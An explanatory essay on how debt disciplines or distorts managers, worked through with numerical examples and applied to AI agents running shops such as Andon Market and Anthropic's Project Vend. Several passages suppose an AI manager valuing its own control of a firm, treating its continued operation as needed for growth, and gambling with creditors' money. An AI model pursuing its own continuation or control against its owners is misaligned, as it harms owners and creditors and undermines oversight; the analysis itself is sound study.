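# Risk-shifting and debt overhang when debt is used to discipline AI managers

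## Debt, equity and the AI-run firm

Firms finance themselves with debt, which is money they borrow, and equity, which is money their owners put in. The mix affects how managers behave. A large debt leaves managers little cash to hoard or waste, and some economists recommend debt for that reason. But debt also rewards gambling, because creditors bear much of the loss when a gamble fails. Economists call this risk-shifting, or asset substitution. Debt can also lead a firm to refuse a safe and worthwhile investment because its existing creditors would take too much of the gain, which is known as debt overhang. Economists developed these arguments for human managers. Some businesses now let AI agents decide how to spend money, and it is not obvious which of the arguments still hold for them.

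### Who gets what when the debt falls due

Suppose a firm must repay an amount D on a fixed date, and that on this date everything it has is worth V. Creditors come first. They receive D if the firm has that much, and otherwise they receive whatever there is. Owners get the remainder:

- creditors receive min(V, D), the smaller of the two amounts
- owners receive max(V − D, 0), the surplus over the debt if there is one and nothing if there is not

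If the firm owes its creditors D = 80 and turns out to be worth 110, the creditors receive 80 and the owners 30. If it turns out to be worth 60, the creditors receive 60 and the owners nothing. The firm has then defaulted, meaning it has failed to pay a debt when due, and its managers can lose control of it. The creditors are 20 short, but they cannot collect the 20 from the owners' private savings because limited liability means owners can lose only what they put in.

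The payoffs to owners and creditors always add up to V, so for any given V the debt only determines how it is divided. But debt changes which values of V each side prefers, and most of the problems with debt come from this. If a firm owes 80, its owners get nothing whether it is worth 0 or 79, and its creditors gain nothing if its value rises from 80 to 200.

Leverage is the share of a firm's financing that is debt, so a firm with 80 of debt and 20 of equity has leverage of 80 per cent. The net present value of an investment is what it is worth today minus what it costs. If interest is zero and people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, net present value is the expected return minus the cost. An investment with a positive net present value is worth making, whoever receives the proceeds.

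### The manager with spare cash

When a firm has funded every worthwhile investment and still has cash, its owners would like to have that cash, but the manager who controls it may prefer to keep it or spend it on expanding the firm and, with it, the manager's own job. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) called the value lost when a decision-maker's interests differ from those of the people it acts for "agency costs". They traced these costs to debt as well as to outside equity, so they did not treat debt as a costless remedy.

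The lecture notes *Agency Models of Capital Structure* reduce the half of their theory that concerns equity to a short model. A founder has R in cash, raises E by selling shares, and keeps a fraction α of the firm. The founder then invests I, which makes the firm worth V(I), and spends the rest on perks. Perks here include an expensive office and business trips, but also pet projects with a negative net present value and growth that does not pay. The founder's payoff is

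αV(I) + (R + E − I)

The founder gets the full value of a dollar spent on perks but only a share, α, of what a dollar of investment produces. The founder therefore stops investing once the last dollar adds 1/α dollars to the firm's value. A sole owner (α = 1) invests until the last dollar adds one dollar, which is the efficient point, while a half-owner (α = 1/2) stops when it still adds two.

For example, suppose V(I) = 20√I and the founder has 100 to spend. A sole owner invests all 100, and the firm is worth 200. A half-owner invests 25, which makes the firm worth 100, and spends the other 75 on perks. Counting the perks at full value, the total is 175 instead of 200, and the difference of 25 is the agency cost. Outside investors who anticipate this pay less for their shares, so the founder bears the loss.

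If the founder borrows the money instead, the lender gets a fixed sum and the founder keeps every further dollar of value. That puts α back at 1 and removes the distortion. This result depends on the model's assumptions that nothing is uncertain and that the firm always earns enough to repay.

In the model, a hired manager who owns no shares (α = 0) invests nothing and spends everything on perks. The economist Michael Jensen later centred an argument for debt on the spare cash itself, which he called free cash flow. He argued that managers cannot waste cash that the firm must pay to its lenders.

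### How far AI-run firms have got

Here, an AI manager is an AI agent, or a group of them, that decides how a firm spends its money. An AI-run firm is one in which AI managers make the day-to-day and investment decisions, whoever owns it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes AI agents as systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, and applies the economics of agency to them. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Debt is partly an incentive device, so his doubt applies to it too.

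The real cases are small shops. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* is the developer's account of the trial. The agent, called Claudius, was told to make a profit by buying from wholesalers and selling to staff. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". This resembles a default, but the shop had no lender, so D was zero in the notation above and the owners bore any losses.

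The agent lost money at first. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that customers goaded it into steep discounts, and that Anthropic thought the model might have been trying too hard to be helpful, making decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This is an unusual agency cost because the manager wasted the owners' money without consuming any of it. The perks model doesn't account for a manager that gives away the owners' money to please customers.

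In a second phase, the developers gave Claudius customer-tracking software and added two agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as chief executive. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. Anthropic reports that results seemed to stabilise and then improve, and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the developers kept changing the set-up, the improvement is hard to attribute to any single change.

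Andon Labs, which also builds Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business for testing models, later began opening real shops. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. It found contractors, picked the stock, set the prices and hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Another of its agents, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and the café took in about $1,068 in its first week.

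Fortune (2026) describes each operation as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages, and quotes the founders as saying it has zero human "decision-makers". Other accounts describe less autonomy. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and that harder cases go to a board at Andon Labs. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that large capital expenditures need the board's approval. A language model's remarks about its own job are weak evidence (Luna called itself the shop's owner and later in the same conversation said that Andon Labs owns all of it), but people outside the company give similar accounts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that humans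 still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, and a clerk who felt he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

The agent does have some authority over people. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the relevant policy but needed a reminder of it. So the AI runs Andon Market's daily business but only partly controls its investment, which matters more for debt.

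The business is not profitable either. Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, Observer reported in May. By September, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate account that Slashdot quotes. That is a loss of roughly $8,000 a month, which fits Luna's own figures, and at that pace the money will run out in seven or eight months. The founders hope to keep Luna going for the full three-year lease, which will take either much better sales or more of their money. A manager whose parent company covers the losses does not face the threat that debt is supposed to create.

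The managers of these shops show little sign of enriching themselves. Luna told Sherwood News that it receives no salary and holds no equity, so its α in the model is zero, yet it has not spent the budget on anything that looks like a perk. The recorded waste looks like error, such as eggs nobody could cook and bottled water that Luna kept reordering until a human asked why. Fear of default can deter a manager whose aims differ from the owners', but it is less clear how it would help with one that has not noticed it is wasting money. More capable agents may make fewer such mistakes, and they may also pursue their own aims more effectively, but evidence from shops this small cannot settle either point.

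### Has an AI manager ever borrowed?

There is little public evidence of AI-run firms borrowing. Luna, the AI that runs a shop in San Francisco, applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The article does not name the lender, give the amount or report whether the application succeeded. Luna's corporate card is also a form of credit, though Andon Labs is presumably liable for the bill.

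The shop's lease is closer to real debt. Rent of $7,500 a month for three years totals $270,000, far more than Luna's $100,000 budget, and the landlord is owed the same amount however badly the shop does. But Andon Labs signed the lease. If a separate limited-liability company with only Luna's budget had signed it, the landlord would be like a creditor whose money an AI manager could gamble away.

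Bank of Bots, an American startup that offers accounts and credit lines to AI agents, says it has made the world's first loan to an AI agent that manages the loan itself. According to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, the agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Its human operator passed the identity checks. The lender judged the agent's credit from its record of past payments and expects it to handle repayment alone. This account rests on the company's announcement, which omits the size of the loan and, more importantly, who pays if the agent does not. The borrower is also an agent with a digital wallet rather than a firm with separate owners and creditors.

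No published study appears to have given the same AI manager different amounts of debt and compared what it does. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from theory, from firms with human managers, and from tests of how language models behave when money is short.

### One firm, three projects

A small example makes the conflict concrete. A firm has 100 in cash and owes D in a year. Interest is zero and everyone is risk-neutral. The firm's AI manager can choose one of three projects, each of which uses up the whole 100:

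- a safe project, which returns 110 for certain
- a gamble, which returns 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing
- a wasteful project, which returns 60 for certain and gives the manager more to control

A control benefit is something a manager gains from staying in charge, apart from any share in the firm's value, and loses if the firm defaults. Having more to control is one such benefit. Whether an AI manager has this benefit depends on how its developers trained and instructed it. The example assumes that it does.

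The net present values are 10 for the safe project, −20 for the gamble and −40 for the wasteful project. The table shows what owners and creditors receive on average, without debt and with a debt of 80.

| Project | Expected value | Owners, D = 0 | Creditors, D = 0 | Owners, D = 80 | Creditors, D = 80 | Chance of default, D = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 110 | 110 | 0 | 30 | 80 | 0% |
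| Gamble | 80 | 80 | 0 | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Wasteful | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100% |

At D = 80, the gamble has a 40% chance of succeeding, which would pay creditors 80 and owners 120. If it fails, neither receives anything. The gamble's expected value is therefore 32 for creditors and 48 for owners.

Without debt, the owners prefer the safe project, but a manager that values its control benefit may choose the wasteful one. That choice costs the owners 50 and doesn't lead to default, because the firm owes nothing. With a debt of 80, the wasteful project is certain to end in default and the manager would lose its control benefit, so it no longer has a reason to choose that project. But the debt also makes the owners prefer the gamble, which now brings them 48 while the safe project brings them only 30, even though the gamble is worth 30 less than the safe project to owners and creditors together.

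The table alone doesn't show whether debt heavy enough to stop the waste would also lead to the gamble. The manager makes that choice, and an AI manager might pursue the owners' payoff, its own control of the firm, or something that neither its owners nor its lenders intended.

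## The case for debt as a discipline on managers

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) gives several reasons why managers hold on to free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every worthwhile project. Paying it out shrinks the resources managers control. It also means they must raise money for the next project from outside investors, who will question them in ways that nobody does when they spend the firm's own cash. Managers also favor growth because their pay tends to rise with sales and because a firm that rewards middle managers with promotions must keep creating new posts.

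Competition limits this kind of waste in many industries. Jensen thought competition was often weaker in businesses that earn much more than their resources could earn elsewhere, and those are the businesses that generate free cash flow. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, describes the typical case as a firm with a cash cow, a set of assets that brings in so much money that managers can waste it with little risk of the firm failing.

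### Why debt binds managers and dividends do not

Managers who want to reassure shareholders can pay out this year's cash through dividends or share buybacks, but they still control next year's cash. Announcing a "permanent" dividend increase is a weak promise because managers can cut the dividend later. Share prices fall sharply when firms cut dividends, which fits the idea that investors expect managers to misuse the cash they keep.

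Jensen proposed that the firm instead give its shareholders bonds in exchange for some of their shares. If the firm later misses a payment of interest or principal, the bondholders can take it to bankruptcy court. He expected the payments to use up cash that managers would otherwise spend as they liked, and the threat of default to help overcome resistance inside the firm to cutting back. He thought that in a hostile takeover, even debt too heavy for the firm to survive in its old form could be useful. The crisis would force managers to cancel expansion plans and sell divisions worth more to someone else, and the proceeds would bring the debt back to a normal level.

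He recommended heavy debt for firms with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, and especially for firms that need to shrink. A fast-growing firm with many profitable projects has less need of it, because it has no free cash flow to waste and must keep going back to investors, who examine its plans each time. Debt also has costs, including the cost of bankruptcy, so a firm should borrow up to the point at which a little more debt would cost as much as it saves. Firms of the type he had in mind are common. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a working paper on his influence, reports that firms at the stage when they distribute cash dominate public equity markets by both value and earnings.

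Luna's shop, Andon Market, loses money, so it has no free cash flow. Jensen's argument would apply better to an AI manager in charge of an established business with steady income and little left to invest in.

### The debt that rules out the wasteful project

The manager of the firm with 100 in cash prefers the wasteful project, which returns 60, because it gives the manager more to control. If the firm owes 60 or less, the manager can choose this project and still pay the creditors. If it owes more, the project ends in default and the manager loses the control that made it attractive. The safe project returns 110, so when the debt is above 60 but no more than 110, it is the only project certain to keep the manager in charge. The gamble does so with probability 0.4.

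How the firm uses the borrowed money matters as much as the amount. Suppose it borrows 80 and pays the money straight to its owners. If the manager then chooses the safe project, the firm repays the lenders their 80 at the end of the year and the owners receive another 30. The owners then have 110, compared with the 60 they would have had if the manager had wasted the cash. Now suppose the firm keeps the 80. It has 180 in cash, spends 100 on the wasteful project and ends the year with 140, made up of 60 from the project and the unspent 80. It can repay the loan, and the manager stays in charge. This is why Jensen specified that the firm should not retain the proceeds.

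The threshold is 60 because the wasteful project returns 60. A project that cost 100 and returned 95 could repay any debt up to 95. To rule out every project that is certain to lose money, the owners would need a debt of 100, and the safe project would then return only 10 more than the debt. Small amounts of waste are therefore harder to prevent with debt than large ones, because the owners must set the debt closer to the level at which a good manager with slightly bad luck would default.

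The threat also depends on when the manager enjoys its benefit. The example assumes that default eliminates the benefit. A manager that valued running a bigger operation for a year, and did not care what happened afterwards, would still choose the wasteful project at a debt of 80.

### The evidence from buyouts and oil companies

Jensen drew on more than a dozen studies of how share prices moved when firms announced a change in their financing. When firms issued debt in exchange for common stock, their share prices rose 21.9 per cent over two days. When they issued common stock in exchange for debt, prices fell 9.9 per cent. Prices also fell slightly, though not always significantly, when firms sold new debt for cash. This is consistent with the case for debt as a discipline, because such a sale gives managers new cash.

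However, Myers offers another explanation for these price movements in *Still Searching for Optimal Capital Structure*. Managers know more about their firm than investors do, so investors take a buyback as a sign that managers think the shares are underpriced, and a share issue as a sign that they think the shares are overpriced. The price can therefore move even if no manager wastes money. His account also allows for a small fall when a firm sells debt, so the share-price studies do not show which explanation is right.

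The oil industry is a better test, because there is separate evidence that the firms were wasting money. Crude prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity just as it was earning high profits. In 1984 the ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimates of the value of each dollar spent ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment company. Phillips, Unocal and Arco bought back between 25 and 53 per cent of their shares and made large cuts in capital spending, the first two when they faced takeover and Arco voluntarily. Their shareholders gained 20 to 35 per cent of market value. Diamond-Shamrock instead cut its cash dividends by 43 per cent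 and increased exploration spending by $100 million a year. Its value fell by 2 per cent on the day of the announcement.

This supports the claim that managers were wasting free cash flow. It is weaker evidence that debt stopped the waste, since the restructured companies also raised dividends and sold assets. The effect of debt is also hard to isolate in leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a firm largely with borrowed money. Ten dollars of debt for each dollar of equity was not unusual, and buyers paid premiums that averaged over 50 per cent. But top managers often received 15 to 20 per cent of the equity, and the investors who organised the deal controlled the board, so any improvement could have come from the managers' shares or the closer supervision. Jensen himself wrote that a thorough test would need more time and another recession.

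The firms that most need debt, by Jensen's argument, don't usually take it on. Myers reports that the most profitable firms in an industry borrow least. He cites a study of American and Japanese manufacturers by Kester (1986) and one by Baskin (1989), who got similar results and cited about a dozen other studies that agree. This is consistent with Jensen's view, because managers who enjoy free cash are unlikely to give it up voluntarily, and in his oil cases the pressure often came from a takeover bid. But it means that somebody other than the manager has to choose the debt. The owners of an AI-run firm are well placed to do this, since they can set the debt before they give the manager the account.

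### How much debt is enough

Debt payments that stop a manager from wasting money in a good year can leave too little for worthwhile investment in a bad one. René Stulz's *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990) models this trade-off. In the model, the manager benefits from investing and so always invests as much as possible. The shareholders are many and small, and they can observe neither the firm's cash flow nor how the manager invests it. Because the manager would benefit from claiming that cash is short in any year, shareholders don't believe the claim even when it is true. The firm therefore cannot simply raise more money in a bad year. Debt payments reduce the money the manager can invest in both good years and bad ones.

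A simplified version shows how to find the best payment. Suppose a firm's cash flow R is equally likely to take any value between 100 and 200. Each of the first 60 units it invests gains 0.3, and each unit beyond that loses 0.2. The firm must pay its creditors F before it invests, and the manager invests everything that remains. The manager overinvests if R − F is more than 60, and the firm misses worthwhile projects if it is less.

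| Payment F | Average loss from overinvestment | Average loss from missed projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

One more unit of debt saves 0.2 if cash turns out to be plentiful and costs 0.3 if it turns out to be short. The best payment is the one at which these balance:

0.2 × P(R > F + 60) = 0.3 × P(R < F + 60)

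This holds when cash is short 40 per cent of the time, which gives F = 80. Better projects would increase the loss from missing them and so call for less debt, as Jensen said of growing firms. No payment removes both losses because the cash flow is uncertain. If it were always 150, a payment of 90 would remove both by leaving exactly 60.

Draining the cash is not enough if the manager can borrow more. *Debt and Seniority* (Hart and Moore, 1995) models a manager who will undertake unprofitable investments as well as profitable ones, and who can pay for a bad project by promising new investors a share of what the firm's existing assets will earn. Long-term debt makes this harder because the existing creditors are senior, meaning that the firm must pay them before anyone who lends later. The debt also needs to be widely held, because scattered creditors cannot easily agree to give up their seniority.

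Suppose the firm has no cash today, its existing assets will bring in A later, and a new project costs I and will return r. New investors can receive at most what is left after the senior debt, A + r − D, and they will put up the money only if this is at least I. So the manager can fund the project only if

r − I ≥ D − A

Suppose the existing assets will earn 100 and a new project costs 50. With no debt, the manager can raise the 50 even for a project that returns 20, because new investors can collect from the existing assets. With senior debt of 100, new investors can count only on the project's earnings, so the manager can still fund a project that returns 60 but not one that returns 20. If the owners know what the existing assets will earn, the best level of senior debt equals that amount. The manager can then raise money for every project that at least breaks even and for no others.

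Owners rarely know A so precisely. If it may be 80 or 120, a debt of 100 allows projects that lose up to 20 when A is 120 and blocks projects that would gain less than 20 when A is 80. The second error is a form of debt overhang. Firms should therefore carry more debt when their existing assets are valuable and less when their future projects are likely to be good. Hart and Moore also show that there is a best mix of senior and junior debt, and identify conditions under which equity and a single class of senior debt do as well as more complicated contracts.

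Both models assume that neither persuasion nor pay can change the manager's taste for investment. Debt controls how much the manager can spend but doesn't change what it wants. In the three-project firm, by contrast, the manager could still waste the money and holds back only to avoid default. This difference matters when the manager is an AI agent.

### A payment that anyone can check

It is hard to supervise an AI manager by reading its plans. The manager may make thousands of small decisions, and Kolt's doubts about monitoring apply to all of them. Checking a debt payment is much easier. A creditor can see whether the money arrived on the agreed date without understanding the business, the model or its reasons, and without deciding whether a purchase was foolish or merely unlucky.

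Jensen's work, as Stulz describes it, offers two remedies for managerial waste: debt and larger equity stakes for managers. Luna owns no shares, and it is unclear how owning some would affect a language model's decisions. If an equity stake does not motivate an AI manager, its owners have more reason to consider tools that limit its cash, such as debt.

But if a payment is due only once a year, creditors learn nothing from it between due dates, and an agent that acts quickly can waste a great deal in that time. More frequent payments would expose trouble sooner, but they would also cause more defaults over short-lived dips in cash. An on-time payment is also weak evidence if the manager borrowed the money elsewhere. Hart and Moore's mechanism helps only if the new lender can see the older debt, and a firm offering instant credit to AI agents might not look for it.

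### Does software need discipline?

One could object that none of this applies to software. Jensen's managers wanted power, pay and promotion, but an AI agent has no career or salary. If it spends money badly, it has misunderstood its task or lacks the ability to do it, and the owner should rewrite its instructions or switch to a better model. On this view, AI managers make mistakes but do not create agency costs, which require a decision-maker with interests of its own. Threatening them with default would therefore be pointless.

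Kolt offers one reply, which treats agency problems as a product of delegation. He identifies three that arise with AI agents: they may know things that the people they act for do not, they have discretion over how to act, and their loyalty is uncertain. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not said which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. The agent has to settle these questions, and even if it wants nothing for itself, it may settle them in ways the user would reject.

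This convincingly explains why value might be lost. It is a weaker argument for debt in particular, because a vague instruction causes waste without creating any fear of default.

The case for the threat is stronger when an agent's goals favour size. An agent that a developer trains to increase sales, or that an owner tells to expand the business, may pick the wasteful project in the example just as an ambitious executive would, whether or not it has interests. If it also treats staying in operation as necessary for further growth, a debt above 60 gives it a reason not to pick that project. The owners need to know whether the agent's choice changes when the debt rises from 60 to 61, and they could test this without first settling whether software has interests.

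Using debt to drain cash works whatever the agent's goals are. In the simplified version of Stulz's 1990 model, a payment of 80 leaves the manager with 80 less to spend, whether the money would have gone to empire-building or to eggs for a kitchen without a stove. So the objection defeats the threat of default, at least for an agent that merely makes mistakes, but it doesn't defeat the use of debt to drain cash.

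However, an owner could get much the same effect from a spending limit, without a creditor. A company like Andon Labs can impose one on Luna by changing the limit on a card. Small shareholders in a large corporation cannot easily limit a chief executive's spending, which is a large part of why Jensen wanted debt. Debt adds something when the owners are too scattered or inattentive to enforce a limit, or are likely to relax it each time the agent presents a persuasive plan, because a creditor who is owed a fixed sum has no reason to be lenient.

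## The case that leverage makes managers gamble

The fixed claim that makes creditors strict also gives owners a reason to gamble with the creditors' money. In Jensen and Meckling's theory, an entrepreneur could avoid the agency costs of outside shareholders by owning all the shares and borrowing the rest of the money. They used the incentive to gamble to partly explain why few large firms do this. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000, because the entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to choose investments with very high payoffs and very little chance of success, like someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of their own.

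### Switching to the riskier project

*Agency Models of Capital Structure* explains the incentive with a game. A player can take $70 in cash or pick one of two sealed envelopes, one containing $100 and the other empty. An envelope is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral player takes the cash. Now suppose the player must pay a friend $50 out of any winnings but owes nothing if the envelope is empty. Taking the cash leaves the player with $20. Picking an envelope leaves the player with $50 half the time, or $25 on average, so the player picks an envelope. The friend then receives $25 on average instead of a certain $50.

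In Jensen and Meckling's model, an owner who also manages the firm chooses between two projects that cost the same and are worth the same, but one is riskier. If the owner chooses the project before selling debt and shares, the riskier one offers no advantage, because buyers can see what they are paying for. But an owner who borrows first can promise the safer project, sell bonds at a price based on that promise, and then switch to the riskier one. The bonds then lose value, and the owner's shares gain the same amount.

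The owner can profit from switching to the riskier project even if that project is worth less in total. The owner's gain equals the creditors' loss minus the fall in the firm's value, so the owner profits whenever the creditors' loss is larger than that fall.

The firm with 100 in cash has this choice, between a certain 110 and a 0.4 chance of 200. If it owes D, the owners prefer the gamble when

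0.4(200 − D) > 110 − D

80 − 0.4D > 110 − D

0.6D > 30

D > 50

Without debt, the safe project is worth 30 more to the owners than the gamble. Each unit of debt costs them a full unit if they choose the safe project but only 0.4 if they choose the gamble, because they repay only when it succeeds. The safe project's advantage therefore shrinks by 0.6 per unit of debt and disappears at a debt of 50. At a debt of 80, switching to the gamble gains the owners 18 but costs the creditors 48, a net loss of 30.

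More generally, if the safe project returns S and the gamble returns H with probability p, the owners prefer the gamble when the debt exceeds (S − pH)/(1 − p). The numerator is the average value lost by gambling, and the denominator is the probability that the gamble fails. If two gambles have the same average return, the one less likely to succeed becomes attractive to the owners at a lower debt. For example, a gamble that returned 800 with probability 0.1 would also be worth 80 on average, but the owners would prefer it at any debt above about 33.

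Most firms have many risky projects to choose from, so the change is likely to be more gradual. In another example in the lecture notes, a risky project is equally likely to return any amount between 0 and 100. The average is 50, so a firm without debt would choose any safe project that returned more than 50. The owners of a firm that owes D choose the safe project only if it returns more than 50 + D²/200. A debt of 20 raises this minimum to 52, a debt of 50 to 62.5, and a debt of 80 to 82. The owners therefore reject safe projects that are far better than the gamble only when the firm has borrowed heavily.

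Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had published a similar example in 1972, but they thought the conflict was probably unimportant in practice. They argued that an investment that adds more to a firm's value than it costs generally benefits shareholders and also makes the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that the conflict's importance was an empirical question, and that shareholders could also benefit from projects that reduce the firm's total value. Both points hold in the example. At a debt of 80, the owners would receive 20 if the firm kept its cash and 30 if it chose the safe project, but the gamble would benefit them even more.

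### Lenders charge for the gamble in advance

Suppose the firm promises to repay 80 and pays whatever it borrows straight to its owners. Lenders who expect the safe project will lend 80. If the owners then switch to the gamble, they have the 80 plus an equity stake worth 48, and this total of 128 is more than the safe project could produce. Lenders who understand the owners' incentives will lend only 32 for the same promise, which leaves the owners with 32 + 48 = 80. With no debt, the owners would have chosen the safe project and had 110.

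The owners therefore bear the whole loss of 30 when they borrow. Jensen and Meckling concluded that creditors do not lose on average as long as they correctly judge the owner's motives and opportunities. Once the owners have the money, they would rather break their promise to choose the safe project. Before borrowing, they would pay up to 30 to make that promise believable, which is why they may agree to covenants that limit what the firm can do.

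A higher interest rate does not solve the problem. If the owners want to raise 50 or less, lenders can lend without interest, because the owners will choose the safe project. If they want to raise 60, lenders cannot accept a promise to repay 60, because a debt of that size leads to the gamble, which pays off only 40 per cent of the time, so the promise is worth 24. Lenders need a promise of 150, which is worth 60 at those odds. The interest rate therefore jumps from zero to 150 per cent, and at that rate the safe project would not earn enough to repay the loan even if the manager chose it.

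Lenders to an AI-run firm would have to judge how its AI manager will behave, which may be difficult when they have few past loans to compare. They would also have to consider that an owner could borrow while a cautious AI manager was in charge and then rewrite its instructions or replace the model. That would have the same effect as switching projects, and the lenders might not notice until the firm missed a payment.

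### Equity as a call option

Shares in an indebted firm work like a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. When the debt falls due, the owners can in effect buy the firm from its creditors by repaying the amount owed, D. They do so if the firm's value, V, is more than D and otherwise walk away, so they receive max(V − D, 0). A wider spread of outcomes therefore raises their possible gain without raising their maximum loss.

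Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of such options in 1973. With zero interest and a year until the debt falls due, it gives the value of equity as

E = V × N(d₁) − D × N(d₂)

d₁ = ln(V/D)/σ + σ/2

d₂ = d₁ − σ

Here V is the firm's value today, and σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. Suppose the firm is worth 100 and owes 80.

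| Volatility | Equity | Debt | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.2 | 78.8 | 100 |
| 60% | 32.6 | 67.4 | 100 |

Raising volatility from 20 to 60 per cent leaves the firm's value at 100 but moves about 11.4 of it from the creditors to the owners. If investors are risk-neutral, the chance of default rises from about 15 to about 47 per cent. The owners would still be slightly better off if the change also reduced the firm's value to 84.

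Jensen and Meckling used this approach to show that owners prefer more risk, but they warned that the formula does not strictly apply once debt affects the firm's decisions. The formula takes the firm's value as given, but they argued that debt can reduce it. So the figures are more reliable for the direction of the incentive than for its exact size.

An AI manager could also shift risk to creditors through decisions that can look ordinary, such as cancelling the insurance, relying on a single cheap supplier or filling the shop with one product. On the option view, these decisions shift risk because each widens the range of what the firm might be worth when the debt falls due.

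### A lawsuit worth more to owners than to creditors

A Delaware court considered this conflict in 1991, in Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe. The film studio MGM had recently been in bankruptcy proceedings and owed a bank a great deal of money. Its controlling shareholder wanted to sell assets and pay down the debt to regain control of the studio, and he complained that its managers were delaying the sales. Chancellor William Allen ruled that the managers had not been disloyal. They could reasonably suspect that a shareholder in a hurry would accept fire-sale prices, and in a firm close to insolvency they owed their loyalty to the company as a whole.

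Allen explained his reasoning in a footnote, using the example of a firm whose only asset is a $51 million court judgment that the losing side has appealed. The firm owes its bondholders $12 million. The appeal court has a 25 per cent chance of upholding the full award, a 70 per cent chance of cutting it to $4 million, and a 5 per cent chance of overturning it, so the judgment is worth $15.55 million on average. The losing side offers to settle, and Allen considered offers of $12.5 million and $17.5 million.

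The creditors would accept either offer, since both pay them in full. If the firm continues with the appeal, it has a 75 per cent chance of being unable to repay them. The owners receive $39 million from the appeal if the court upholds the full award and nothing otherwise, so the appeal is worth $9.75 million to them on average.

| Decision | Firm receives | Creditors receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
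| Settle for $12.5 million | 12.50 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| Settle for $17.5 million | 17.50 | 12.00 | 5.50 |
| Continue with the appeal | 15.55 | 5.80 | 9.75 |

(Amounts in millions of dollars, on average.)

The firm should accept $17.5 million, because that is more than the judgment is worth. But the owners would reject any offer below $21.75 million. Refusing this one would gain them $4.25 million and cost the creditors $6.2 million. The creditors would accept any offer above $5.8 million, even one far below the value of the judgment, so their wishes are no better a guide. Jensen and Meckling likewise noted that creditors with enough power over a manager could make a firm take too little risk.

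Allen thought directors should take the best offer above $15.55 million and refuse anything lower. He added that a director who felt a duty only to shareholders would decide differently. The wording of an AI manager's instructions could matter in the same way. A faithful agent would refuse the $17.5 million offer if told to maximise the value of the owners' shares, but accept it if told to maximise the value of the firm.

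### Gambling for resurrection

The incentive becomes much stronger when a firm can no longer repay its debts by ordinary means. Suppose the firm with 100 in cash owes 120. The safe project returns 110, so the firm would certainly default and the owners would get nothing. The gamble gives them 80 with probability 0.4, or 32 on average. They would prefer even a gamble that returned 200 with probability 0.05, which would give them 4 on average. Economists call it gambling for resurrection when a firm takes a bad bet because only a lucky outcome can avert default.

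The standard example is the crisis in American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Thrifts took deposits, which the federal government insured, and mostly made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more while their old loans still paid the earlier, lower rates. According to *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer 1993), the industry's total liabilities exceeded its assets by more than $100 billion at the start of the decade, and many of the insolvent thrifts had been run honestly.

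Closing them would have exhausted the insurance fund, so the government relaxed the rules. It cut the capital that thrifts were required to hold from 5 to 3 per cent of their assets and let them use generous accounting. A 1982 law removed the limits on the interest they could pay depositors and on many of the assets they could buy. Most insolvent thrifts stayed open. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, counts 43 insolvent thrifts in 1980, 415 in 1982 and 705 in 1985.

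An insolvent thrift that stays open is like the firm that owes 120. Its owners have nothing left to lose, and they keep part of any large gain. The pricing that Jensen and Meckling expected did not restrain them, because insured depositors had no reason to ask what a thrift did with their money, and the government insurer's premiums did not depend on risk. A thrift could attract more deposits by offering a higher rate. The FDIC estimates that the thrift failures of 1982 cost about $1.5 billion and those of 1988 about $46.7 billion.

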